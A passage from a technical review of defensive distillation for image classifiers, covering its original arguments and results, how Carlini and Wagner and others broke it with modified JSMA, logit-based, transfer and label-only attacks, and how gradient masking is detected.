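| Cat | 8 | 97.9% | 51.2% | 31.0% |
| Fox | 4 | 1.8% | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| Dog | 2 | 0.24% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
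| Rabbit | 0 | 0.03% | 10.3% | 20.8% |

Changing the temperature $T$ of a trained network doesn't change the order of the classes, so it never changes the predicted label. As $T$ grows, every probability approaches one divided by the number of classes.

### The procedure

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20.
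2. Run this network on its own training pictures at the same temperature and record the probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same pictures, using the soft labels and the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Both networks have the same design, so the second is no smaller than the first. Papernot and colleagues also departed from the original method in two less obvious ways. They trained the first network at high temperature, whereas Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature only to produce the soft labels. They also trained the second network on soft labels alone, although Hinton and colleagues had found that adding the correct labels with a small weight improved results.

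The defence was easy to adopt. It needs a second training run, but it doesn't change the network's design or slow the classifier down.

It is less clear what the second network should gain. Its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match the first network's exactly, so ideal training would reproduce the first network, as Papernot and colleagues acknowledged. They attributed the second network's better behaviour to real training being approximate and using a limited number of pictures.

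### The argument from small gradients

Their main argument concerns the Jacobian, the table of slopes that gives how fast each class probability changes as each pixel changes. It has four premises:

1. For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every entry in the Jacobian smaller.
2. Training at high temperature stores this lower sensitivity in the weights.
3. Setting the temperature back to 1 does not alter the weights, so the lower sensitivity remains.
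4. A network with small gradients is robust, because an attacker has to change the picture more to change the output.

For the first premise they differentiated the softmax. The slopes for class $i$, which form one row of the Jacobian, come out as

$$\nabla_x F_i = \frac{F_i}{T} \Big(\nabla_x Z_i - \sum_l F_l \, \nabla_x Z_l\Big)$$

Raising the temperature shrinks the factor $1/T$, which reduces the slopes, but it also changes the probabilities in the formula, which can increase the slopes. If a pixel affects only class $i$'s logit, the slope is $F_i(1 - F_i)/T$ times the slope of that logit. In the example above, going from $T = 1$ to $T = 20$ cuts this multiplier for "cat" from 0.020 to 0.011 but raises it for "dog" from 0.0024 to 0.0088. The premise is therefore not true in general, but it holds once the temperature is large compared with the gaps between the logits.

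Even where the first premise holds, it gives no protection by itself. If the logits stay the same, returning to $T = 1$ restores every slope to its original value. The defence therefore depends on the second premise, that training at high temperature changes the weights in a useful way. Papernot and colleagues offered this as an intuition, saying that the lower sensitivity is "in a way" encoded in the weights. They said this matched their experiments but that "further formal analysis is needed". The derivation also leaves out that training at a high temperature can make the logits larger.

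Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, tested temperature separately from the rest of the procedure. They trained single networks at various temperatures, with no second network and no soft labels, and tested them at $T = 1$. Under 20 steps of untargeted PGD with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 at the ordinary temperature had 0% accuracy, while the same design kept 91.1% when trained at $T = 30$ and 94.3% at $T = 100$. So training at high temperature has an effect that survives the return to $T = 1$. The networks were still vulnerable to other attacks, though. A version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with the same budget cut accuracy at $T = 100$ to 37.3%, and Xuan and colleagues write that the networks have no robustness to targeted attacks. They attribute the PGD result to the gradient, which is weak and points towards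 all the wrong classes at once, and so gives an untargeted attack little guidance.

The fourth premise is mistaken because the slope of the output at a picture does not give the distance to a class boundary. The gradient describes only what happens very close to the picture, and the output can be flat there even if a boundary is nearby. Biggio, Corona and colleagues ran into this problem in 2013 with their PDF detectors, an early case of hidden gradients. Papernot and colleagues raised much the same objection to double backpropagation, a training method that penalises large gradients. They wrote that limiting sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains the network only very near the training pictures and so does not solve the problem.

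### The argument from generalisation

They also argued that soft labels help a network to generalise, or perform well on pictures outside its training set. If a badly written 7 looks rather like a 1, a hard label still trains the network to give every class except 7 a probability of zero. A soft label of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1 includes the information that the two digits have similar shapes. In their view, hard labels force the network into overconfident predictions, and soft labels keep it from fitting individual pictures too tightly.

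Papernot and colleagues used a theorem from learning theory to make this argument more precise. The theorem says that a training method generalises if it has two properties. Its loss on the training set must get close to the lowest possible value as the set grows, and it must be stable, meaning that replacing one training picture hardly changes the trained model's loss on any picture. They argued that a suitable temperature makes defensive distillation stable, because two training sets that differ in one picture then produce almost the same soft labels. They added that distillation meets the first condition because its training objective minimises the training loss, so the theorem should apply.

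They said they had not strictly proved this, because nobody can guarantee that training a deep network finds the lowest loss. The argument has another gap, because the theorem needs the trained networks to behave similarly, and similar soft labels do not guarantee that. At a very high temperature, all soft labels are nearly uniform, so they are similar whatever the network has learned.

Even a complete proof would provide little evidence about attacks, because the theorem covers new pictures from the same source as the training pictures, and an attacker's pictures don't come from that source. Later theory has the same limit. According to Fang and colleagues, soft labels can improve learning because they are less noisy than hard labels, provided the first model's probabilities are close to the true ones. That is a reason to expect better accuracy on ordinary pictures.

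The claim about overconfidence also conflicts with the paper's own measurements. For CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over the test set, counting wrong answers as zero. The average rose from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$. The network at $T = 20$ was right on 81.39% of pictures, so its mean confidence on those pictures must have been about 99.6%. The soft labels had not made the finished classifier less confident.

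### The attack used in the tests

To test the defence, the researchers used their own Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe it as follows for MNIST:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current picture.
2. For each pair of pixels, add up the slopes for the target class (call the sum $\alpha$) and the slopes for all the other classes ($\beta$).
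3. Among the pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, choose the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$.
4. Set both pixels to their maximum value and remove them from the search.
5. Repeat until the network gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

Searching for single pixels would be too strict, because few meet both conditions. Suppose that when brightened, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined, while a second has slopes of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but together they have $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, so the attack can use the pair.

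On an undefended MNIST network, JSMA reached its target in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average when it succeeded, or about 32 of 784. The defence paper stops the attack at 112 changed pixels, or 14.29% of the image, a limit that came from a study of human readers. In the study's main test, 184 people looked at 1,707 altered digits. They named about 90% correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels and 71% when it had changed more, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits.

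It applied the same limit of 112 features to CIFAR-10, where each picture has 3,072 features, one per colour value. That limit is only 3.6% of the picture and was based on a study of black-and-white digits. JSMA still succeeded often on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, so the limit was not too tight for the attack to work, but the test does not show whether slightly more changes would have defeated the distilled network.

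JSMA as first published uses the slopes of the logits, because the softmax can produce extreme values. Carlini and Wagner (2016) report in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the defence's inventors said they had instead used the softmax probabilities when attacking distilled networks. This mattered because when a network is almost certain of its answer, changing any single pixel barely changes its probabilities.

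### The 2015 results

Papernot and colleagues took 100 random test pictures from each dataset and tried to alter each one so that the network would misclassify it as each of the nine wrong classes in turn, making 900 targeted attempts per network. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Distillation temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
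| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

(For CIFAR-10 at $T = 20$, the paper also describes a fall from 89.9% to 16.76%, slightly different from the figures in its table.)

At $T = 100$ the attack reached 4 of its 900 targets on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. The differences on MNIST above $T = 20$ amount to nine attempts or fewer, so they are probably due to chance. The fall from more than 790 successes to 46 on CIFAR-10 is far too large for chance to explain.

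In the first distilled row, at $T = 1$, the second network learned from soft labels without extra softening. Attack success fell by about five percentage points on MNIST and rose by about five on CIFAR-10. Soft labels alone therefore gave little or no protection, and almost all of the effect appeared only when the temperature was raised. This fits the experiment by Xuan and colleagues and is evidence against the idea that knowledge about similar classes protected the network.

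Defensive distillation changed accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature tested. At $T = 20$, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues suggested $T = 20$ as a good compromise for MNIST.

They then measured the gradients on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The mean size of the gradient was above 0.001 for 4,763 pictures without distillation and for only 172 with distillation at $T = 100$. It was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 pictures without distillation and for 7,908 with it. They summarised this as a reduction by a factor of $10^{30}$ and took it as a sign that the network had become smoother.

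Their argument cannot explain a $10^{30}$-fold change, because dividing by a temperature of 100 can only make a slope 100 times smaller. Near-certain predictions can explain it, because they push every slope of the softmax towards zero. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, in which a mean below $10^{-40}$ is close to rounding to zero, so the attack had almost no usable gradient for most pictures.

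Finally, Papernot and colleagues measured how many features an attacker has to change. For each test picture, they ran JSMA against all nine wrong classes and took the smallest change. On MNIST the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at $T = 20$, an increase of 790%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at $T = 50$, an increase of 556%.

The MNIST average of 13.79% looks less impressive given that it equals 108 pixels and JSMA stops at 112. Since nearly all of JSMA's attempts at $T = 20$ failed, the average probably consists mostly of failures counted at or near that limit. If so, it adds little information beyond the low success rate. Measuring the real minimum distance would require an attack that succeeds.

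### The comparison with label smoothing

Label smoothing is a simpler way to soften a target. It gives the correct class slightly less than 1 and every other class the same small amount, without using a first network. The defence paper also calls these targets "soft labels". Papernot and colleagues tested label smoothing on MNIST, using 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. JSMA succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with under 1% for the distilled network. They concluded that the protection came from the relative information about classes that distillation provides and label smoothing lacks.

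The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the class information, because the two networks seem to have differed in temperature as well. The paper describes no raised temperature for the smoothed network, and that network's 86% is close to the 91% for distillation at $T = 1$. A smoothed network trained at $T = 100$ was also needed.

They also mention a test by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow in which label smoothing partly resisted FGSM, and suggest that smoothing may stop attacks that need little computation but not stronger iterative ones. Later work shows that some iterative attacks fail too. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) smoothed the labels much more heavily on CIFAR-10, down to 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. The network kept 74.83% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 51.24% for an adversarially trained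 network. An attack that chooses its starting points more carefully and restarts 20 times cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15%, but left the adversarially trained one at 49.13%.

### The 2016 follow-up and the informed attacker

The 2015 tests used only one attack. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that the defence might still be vulnerable to others, such as FGSM and the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues, though they expected it to help against those too. Papernot and McDaniel tested it against FGSM in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016). They repeated the MNIST set-up and attacked all 10,000 test digits with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of digits for the ordinary network and fewer than 1.5% for the network distilled at $T = 100$.

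A result below 1.5% against FGSM is weaker support for defensive distillation than it seems, because FGSM leaves the picture unchanged when the gradients round to zero. The distilled network at $T = 20$ misread 0.95% of unaltered digits, so a result below 1.5% is about what one would expect from unchanged pictures, if the count includes digits that the network gets wrong anyway.

Neither paper tested an attack designed for the defence. Papernot and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that a network has been distilled, but wrote that "it is not clear how he could exploit this". They did not expect an arms race, because they regarded the existing attacks as approximately optimal against any network. This overrated JSMA. In the paper that introduced it, Papernot and colleagues call it a heuristic search without backtracking, so it cannot undo a bad early choice. On undefended MNIST networks,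 it changed more than three times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ attack. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a revised version, states that the original "can now be evaded".

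## How defensive distillation was broken

Defensive distillation was broken in less than a year. In July 2016, the same month that Papernot and McDaniel reported that it also stopped FGSM, Carlini and Wagner broke it with a few small changes to JSMA. In August they followed with a longer paper, which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported success on every image. In both papers, they attribute the defence's apparent strength to the size of the logits, which its inventors had treated as fixed.

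### Training cancels the temperature

Papernot and colleagues argued that a high temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels, and that training stores this lower sensitivity in the weights. Their derivation holds only, in their words, "for fixed values of the logits", but training changes the logits. Cross-entropy loss pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 at any temperature, and a network whose logits are divided by 100 can reach the same loss by making them 100 times larger.

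Carlini and Wagner checked this on their own copies of the networks. The mean $L_1$ norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at $T = 100$, an 83-fold increase. The increase isn't always so close to $T$. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) found logits roughly 15 times larger at $T = 30$, on a network that told two handwritten digits apart.

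Suppose the growth is exact, so that a network with ordinary logits $Z^\circ$ would have logits $TZ^\circ$ if trained at temperature $T$. The slope of class $i$'s probability at temperature $T$ is then

$$\nabla_x F_i = \frac{F_i}{T}\Big(T\,\nabla_x Z^\circ_i - \sum_l F_l\, T\,\nabla_x Z^\circ_l\Big) = F_i\Big(\nabla_x Z^\circ_i - \sum_l F_l\,\nabla_x Z^\circ_l\Big)$$

which is the slope of the ordinary network at temperature 1. The two factors of $T$ cancel, and there is no lower sensitivity for the weights to store. This is the premise that fails.

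When the temperature goes back to 1, the logits are $T$ times too large for the softmax. The probabilities become almost flat around most pictures, but at the boundary between two classes, where both have the same probability, they are $T$ times steeper than in the ordinary network. This doesn't fit the defence paper's description of a smoother model. The boundary doesn't move, because multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change which one is largest. In this idealised case, every adversarial example is therefore exactly as close to the original picture as before.

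### A gap of 8 becomes a gap of 800

In this example, a picture has two possible classes, and the ordinary network gives the correct class a logit 8 higher than the other's. The table shows the bracketed terms of the pixel gradient (each class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class) at each stage of defensive distillation with $T = 100$.

| Network | Logit gap | Gap after dividing by temperature | Wrong class's probability | Bracketed terms (correct, wrong) |
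|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 8 | 0.00034 | −0.00034, 0.00034 |
| Distilled, in training at $T = 100$ | 800 | 8 | 0.00034 | −0.00034, 0.00034 |
| Distilled, in use at $T = 1$ | 800 | 800 | $e^{-800}$, stored as 0 | 0, 0 |
| Distilled, attacker divides logits by 100 | 800 | 8 | 0.00034 | −0.00034, 0.00034 |

The number $e^{-800}$ is about $10^{-347}$, too small for 32-bit arithmetic. The computer stores 0 for the wrong class and exactly 1 for the correct one, so both bracketed terms vanish and the gradient is zero for every pixel. Switching to 64-bit numbers wouldn't help with this picture, since the smallest positive one is about $10^{-324}$. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the gradient, and an attacker who has the weights can do this in one line of code.

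The effect also occurs on harder pictures. A class's probability rounds to zero once its logit is about 104 below the highest one, so if distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, a gap of just over 1 in the ordinary network is enough to cause the rounding. With two classes, a gap of that size corresponds to only 74% confidence in the ordinary network.

The defence paper already contained evidence for this. Papernot and colleagues had measured near-zero gradients on about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Larger logits explain those gradients even if the adversarial examples are as close to the pictures as before.

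### Which attacks the rounding stops

The L-BFGS search, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities all failed on Carlini and Wagner's distilled networks, because the gradients they rely on were almost always zero. L-BFGS, for example, made no progress and stopped. It worked again when Carlini and Wagner replaced its cross-entropy objective with the logit gap, and they write that dividing the logits by $T$ also repairs it. Dividing the logits did not make FGSM work, however, and they could not explain why.

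Katzir and Elovici found that some attacks need no repair. They trained a small network on two randomly chosen MNIST digits, distilled it at $T = 30$ and attacked it in several ways. Untargeted FGSM, the untargeted iterative method and JSMA failed. Targeted FGSM, the targeted iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack got through. (They show this in plots of the logits and give no success rates.)

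Their explanation uses the same bracketed terms. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, whose probability is 1, so its term is 1 − 1 = 0. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class, whose probability is 0, so its term is 0 − 1 = −1, the largest size the term can have. The targeted attack therefore has a strong gradient on the same pictures where the untargeted attack has none.

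Katzir and Elovici's comparison is even stronger evidence than they suggest when there are only two classes, because moving away from one class is then the same as moving towards the other. The targeted and untargeted versions of FGSM both change the pixels according to the sign of the same difference between the two logit gradients, multiplied by a positive probability. In exact arithmetic, they would produce the same image. The targeted version succeeds and the untargeted version fails only because the multiplier in the untargeted version rounds to zero.

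Their conclusion that defensive distillation gives "complete protection" against untargeted attacks therefore goes too far. Distillation stops untargeted attacks that depend on this gradient, but an attacker can use another. Their broader argument, that blocking targeted attacks would make a network impossible to train, also goes too far. A network can have usable gradients and still be hard to fool if the picture has to change a lot before the label does. Adversarial training tries to achieve this.

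This also conflicts with Carlini and Wagner, who define FGSM and L-BFGS in their targeted forms but still report zero gradients. The difference is probably due to software. A program that computes the target's probability, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm loses the information needed to calculate the gradient. A program that computes the softmax and the logarithm together gets a gradient of −1. If so, whether an attack appeared to fail against defensive distillation could depend on which function the programmer called.

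JSMA is also targeted, but it uses the slopes of the probabilities, not of their logarithms. The slope of the target's probability has that probability as a factor, so it becomes zero when the probability rounds to zero. In cross-entropy, taking the slope of the logarithm divides by the same probability, which cancels the factor.

### Why JSMA also fails on the logits

Using logits avoids the rounding, and JSMA in its original form did use them. It still fails on distilled networks, for a different reason.

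JSMA requires $\alpha$ (the summed slopes for the target) to be positive and $\beta$ (the sum for all the other classes) to be negative. This gives equal weight to changes in every logit, although their effects on the softmax probabilities differ. Raising the lowest logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability practically zero, but lowering the highest from 10 to 0 can change the prediction completely. If a change to the picture would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, and leave the rest alone, the attacker should make it, but JSMA's rule excludes it because $\beta$ is positive.

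Carlini and Wagner found it "perhaps surprising" that the attack works even on ordinary networks. They think distillation magnifies the attack's flaw by making all the logits larger, so that irrelevant variation among very unlikely classes keeps it from making useful changes.

Larger logits can't be the full explanation. If every logit were exactly 100 times larger, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would both be 100 times larger for every pair of pixels. Their signs and the ranking of the pairs would stay the same, so JSMA would choose the same pixels. The distilled network's logits must differ from the ordinary network's in some other way too, perhaps in how the logits of unlikely classes change with individual pixels. Carlini and Wagner report only the logits' overall size.

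### The repaired JSMA

The July 2016 attack changed JSMA in three ways:

1. It uses the slopes of the probabilities, after dividing the logits by $T$.
2. It ranks candidates by $\alpha - \beta$ instead of $-\alpha\beta$.
3. It considers one pixel at a time instead of pairs, which makes the search several hundred times faster.

The division accounts for most of the attack's success. Probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in the target's probability is matched by an equal total decrease in the other classes, and $\beta = -\alpha$. The new score is then $2\alpha$, and the attack picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. The old score would be $\alpha^2$, which ranks the useful pixels in the same order. Carlini and Wagner say that the new score gave slightly better results. Rounding may again be the reason, since the square of a very small slope can become zero when the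 slope itself does not.

Carlini and Wagner tested the repaired attack on MNIST with the same network design as the defence paper. Their ordinary network was 99.4% accurate, and the one distilled at $T = 100$ was 99.1% accurate. On the distilled network, the attack reached its target for 96.4% of pictures and changed 36.4 pixels on average, just under 5% of the image. The original JSMA had almost always failed at this temperature. They say that the repaired attack also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100.

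On the ordinary network, the same attack succeeded for 86% of pictures and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner call this comparison not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack on distilled networks, so they don't claim that defensive distillation made the network easier to attack. A better comparison might use the attack that suits each network. The original JSMA reached its target in 97.1% of attempts on an undefended MNIST network and changed about 32 pixels, while the tuned attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on the distilled network and changed 36.4 pixels. These results show very little difference between the two networks, though they come from separate experiments.

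### The Carlini-Wagner attack on distilled networks

The Carlini-Wagner attack needed no changes, because its objective uses the logits without the softmax. Larger logits increase the logit gap relative to the distance term, but the attack searches for the constant $c$ separately for each picture, and a smaller $c$ compensates.

Carlini and Wagner distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at $T = 100$, the setting at which JSMA had succeeded least often. All three of their attacks got the networks to assign the target class to 100% of pictures, even when the target was the hardest of the nine wrong classes. The table compares the mean distances for a randomly chosen target.

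| Distance | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| $L_0$ | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| $L_2$ | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| $L_2$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| $L_\infty$ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| $L_\infty$ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

The $L_0$ results are directly relevant to the defence paper's main measure of robustness, the number of features an attacker has to change to reach the easiest wrong class. Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation increased this number by 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, distillation raised the mean for the easiest class from 8.5 pixels to 10 on MNIST (18%) and from 5.9 to 7.4 on CIFAR-10 (25%).

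(One entry in the published results is almost certainly a misprint. It gives a mean $L_\infty$ distance of 0.002 for the easiest class on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, which is half a brightness level. The attack produces pictures in whole levels, and only about a fifth of the test pictures were misclassified without any change, so the mean should be at least 0.003.)

### Temperature and distance

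If a high temperature made networks robust, adversarial examples should get further from the original images as the temperature rises. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the defence paper. The mean $L_2$ distance found by their own attack did not change with temperature (correlation −0.05). They concluded that a higher temperature "only causes existing attacks to fail more often".

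They ran this test on MNIST alone, and CIFAR-10 turns out to behave differently. *EAD* (2017) introduces an attack that adds a penalty on the total absolute change to the Carlini-Wagner objective. For comparison, it also reports the plain Carlini-Wagner attack on networks distilled at eleven temperatures. The attack reached randomly chosen targets on at least 99.9% of pictures at every temperature. These are some of the mean $L_2$ distances:

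| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2.11 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 2.11 | 0.56 |
| 70 | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 0.61 |

On MNIST the distance goes up and down as temperature increases. Its correlation with temperature over all eleven temperatures is 0.46, which could easily be chance with so few networks. On CIFAR-10 the correlation is 0.85, and the distance rises by about 70% from the lowest temperature to the highest, with most of the rise before $T = 20$. Carlini and Wagner's statement that temperature has no effect on robustness therefore holds for the dataset they tested, but not in general.

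### Is the extra distance worth anything?

Carlini and Wagner write that distillation "added almost no value" and that their $L_\infty$ attack performs about equally well on distilled and undistilled networks. Their MNIST results are consistent with this, but on CIFAR-10 the distances between original and adversarial images were about 80% larger for the distilled network under both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$.

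A larger distance doesn't necessarily mean a more robust network. Every distance an attack finds is an upper bound, and the search may simply work less well on a network with huge logits. An attack that uses neither gradients nor logits provides a useful check, and Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, built one that sees only the label. Their Boundary Attack starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, and walks towards the original:

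1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original picture.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new picture if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
4. Adjust the step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps succeed, and repeat until no further progress is possible.

The size of the logits does not affect this attack. Brendel and colleagues report that the median squared distance per pixel value rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10. The square roots of these figures are comparable with the others.

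| Measurement | Increase in $L_2$ distance, MNIST | Increase in $L_2$ distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, random targets | 25% | 82% |
| *EAD*, Carlini-Wagner attack, random targets | 17% | 57% |
| Brendel and colleagues, untargeted | 8% | 52% |

Three groups found the same pattern, one of them without using gradients, so distillation probably does push CIFAR-10 adversarial examples somewhat further from the original images. None of the papers explains why. Distillation may have reduced overfitting, which was severe in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and slight on MNIST, but this is only a guess. If it is right, the gain was a side effect of better training on one weak network.

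The gain is small in practice. An $L_\infty$ distance of 0.023 is about six brightness levels out of 255, compared with three for the ordinary network. Six levels is still below the eight that tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow, and an attacker who accepts any wrong class needs a smaller change. Brendel and colleagues concluded that defensive distillation does not significantly increase robustness.

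Other defences can achieve the same distance with little effort. In another test, *EAD* retrained an MNIST network on its usual training set plus 9,000 adversarial examples made with the Carlini-Wagner attack. This is a very mild form of adversarial training because it doesn't regenerate the examples as the network changes. It raised the mean $L_2$ distance from 1.97 to 2.47, while distillation at $T = 100$ reached 2.30. The attack still succeeded against both networks on practically every picture.

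So the gain on CIFAR-10 is probably real, and is a small benefit for someone distilling a network for other reasons. But it does not support the defence paper's claim that nearly all attacks fail at $T = 100$, because nearly all attempts succeed when a suitable attack is used.

### Examples carried over from an ordinary network

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence by making adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and applying them to a distilled one. To help the examples transfer, they raised κ, the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed every other logit.

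Transfer between two ordinary networks came close to 100% at κ = 20, but transfer to a distilled network needed κ = 40 to reach a similar rate. The size of the distilled network's logits cannot explain the difference, because κ is measured on the ordinary network used to produce the picture. A boundary further from the pictures would require a larger margin, but in the direct attacks on MNIST it was only slightly further away, which hardly seems enough to double κ. Carlini and Wagner call the difference interesting but do not explain it.

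*EAD* repeated the experiment with more detail on cost. The distances below are means over the examples that transferred.

| κ | Random target: transferred | Mean $L_2$ | Easiest target: transferred | Mean $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 5.4% | 1.10 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 92.9% | 2.67 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 100% | 3.26 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 100% | 4.70 |

For random targets, the Carlini-Wagner attack's transfer rate peaked at 87.4% and then declined at larger margins, because the search often could not find a picture that met them. Carlini and Wagner's figure of 100% at κ = 40 probably refers to untargeted transfer, which they plotted separately. For the hardest target classes, the attack's transfer rate never exceeded 30.5%. The new attack in *EAD* did better, with 98.6% for random targets and 87% for the hardest ones at κ = 50.

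Transfer also requires larger changes to the image. At κ = 40, the mean distance for a random target is more than twice the 2.30 that a direct attack on the distilled network needed. Spread over a whole digit image, that distance is about 45 brightness levels per pixel, which anyone would notice. An attacker with access to the distilled network's weights has no reason to use transfer.

The transfer test is harder to dispute than the direct attack as evidence about the defence. The transferred pictures are made without using the distilled network's gradients, logits or temperature, and the network still misclassifies them. Someone could object that the direct Carlini-Wagner attack exploits a detail of how distilled networks compute their output, which a better implementation would fix, but that objection doesn't apply to the transfer test. Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing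 a defence run the same test, since it works even when the defence leaves an attacker no usable gradient.

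## Gradient masking and how to detect it

Attacks failed on distilled networks because distillation left no usable gradient, although adversarial examples still existed close to the original images. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) call this gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*. They give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training picture. Its output stays constant when a pixel changes slightly, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original classifier anyway.

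### A one-pixel example

Suppose a picture has one pixel, with brightness 0.3, people would call anything below 0.9 "dark", and three classifiers all correctly label the picture "dark". The logit gap in the table is the logit for "dark" minus the logit for "light". The label changes where the gap reaches zero.

| Classifier | Logit gap | Gap at 0.3 | Slope of the loss at 0.3 | Pixel after FGSM, ε = 0.25 | Label after FGSM | Distance to boundary |
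|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $20(0.5 - x)$ | 4 | 0.36 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.2 |
| Masked | $2000(0.5 - x)$ | 400 | 0, after rounding | 0.30 | right | 0.2 |
| Robust | $5(0.9 - x)$ | 3 | 0.24 | 0.55 | right | 0.6 |

FGSM fails on both the masked classifier and the robust one, so its success rate does not distinguish them. The masked classifier has the same boundary as the ordinary one and the same label at every pixel value, and differs only in that its output is flat around the picture. The robust classifier's slope there is still two thirds as steep as the ordinary one's, although its boundary is three times as far away.

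Two other tests distinguish the masked classifier from the robust one. The first is to run both on the value 0.55, which FGSM found on the ordinary classifier. Only the masked classifier mislabels it. The second is to raise ε to 0.7. FGSM then moves the robust classifier's pixel to 1.0 and changes its label, but still leaves the masked classifier's pixel at 0.3.

### The substitute-model experiment

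The inventors of defensive distillation, working with Goodfellow and others, applied the first of these tests to distilled networks. Their attacker sees only the labels that the target network returns, and builds a substitute for it:

1. Collect a small set of pictures, such as 100 digits, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on those labels.
3. For each picture, compute the slopes of the substitute's output for the label the target gave. Add a copy of the picture, shifted according to the signs of those slopes.
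4. Ask the target to label the new pictures, retrain the substitute, and repeat from step 3 for a few rounds.
5. Run an attack such as FGSM on the substitute, and submit the resulting pictures to the target.

Step 3 places the new queries in directions in which the substitute's output is changing, where more labels are most useful. Each round doubles the set, so three rounds starting from 100 digits take 800 queries. That was enough to attack MNIST classifiers that the researchers had trained on two commercial services. With logistic regression as the substitute and ε = 0.3, the attack fooled Amazon's classifier on 96.19% of digits and Google's on 88.94%.

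Neither service offered defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues trained their own distilled MNIST networks at $T$ = 5, 10 and 100. They attacked each network with FGSM over a range of perturbation sizes, first directly and then through an undistilled substitute trained on labels from the network. At all three temperatures, the direct attack failed and the attack through the substitute succeeded.

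The attacker who could see the weights did worse than the one who could see only labels, which is strange if distillation makes a network robust. Papernot and colleagues hypothesized that distillation reduces the gradients close to the training pictures, while the undistilled substitute keeps the gradients FGSM needs. This is consistent with the rounding that Carlini and Wagner found. The label-only attack also requires less of the attacker than the high-confidence transfer attack, which started from a network trained on labelled data.

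The same paper ran the comparison on networks with adversarial training, using FGSM examples at two different budgets. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training ε | Attack ε | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
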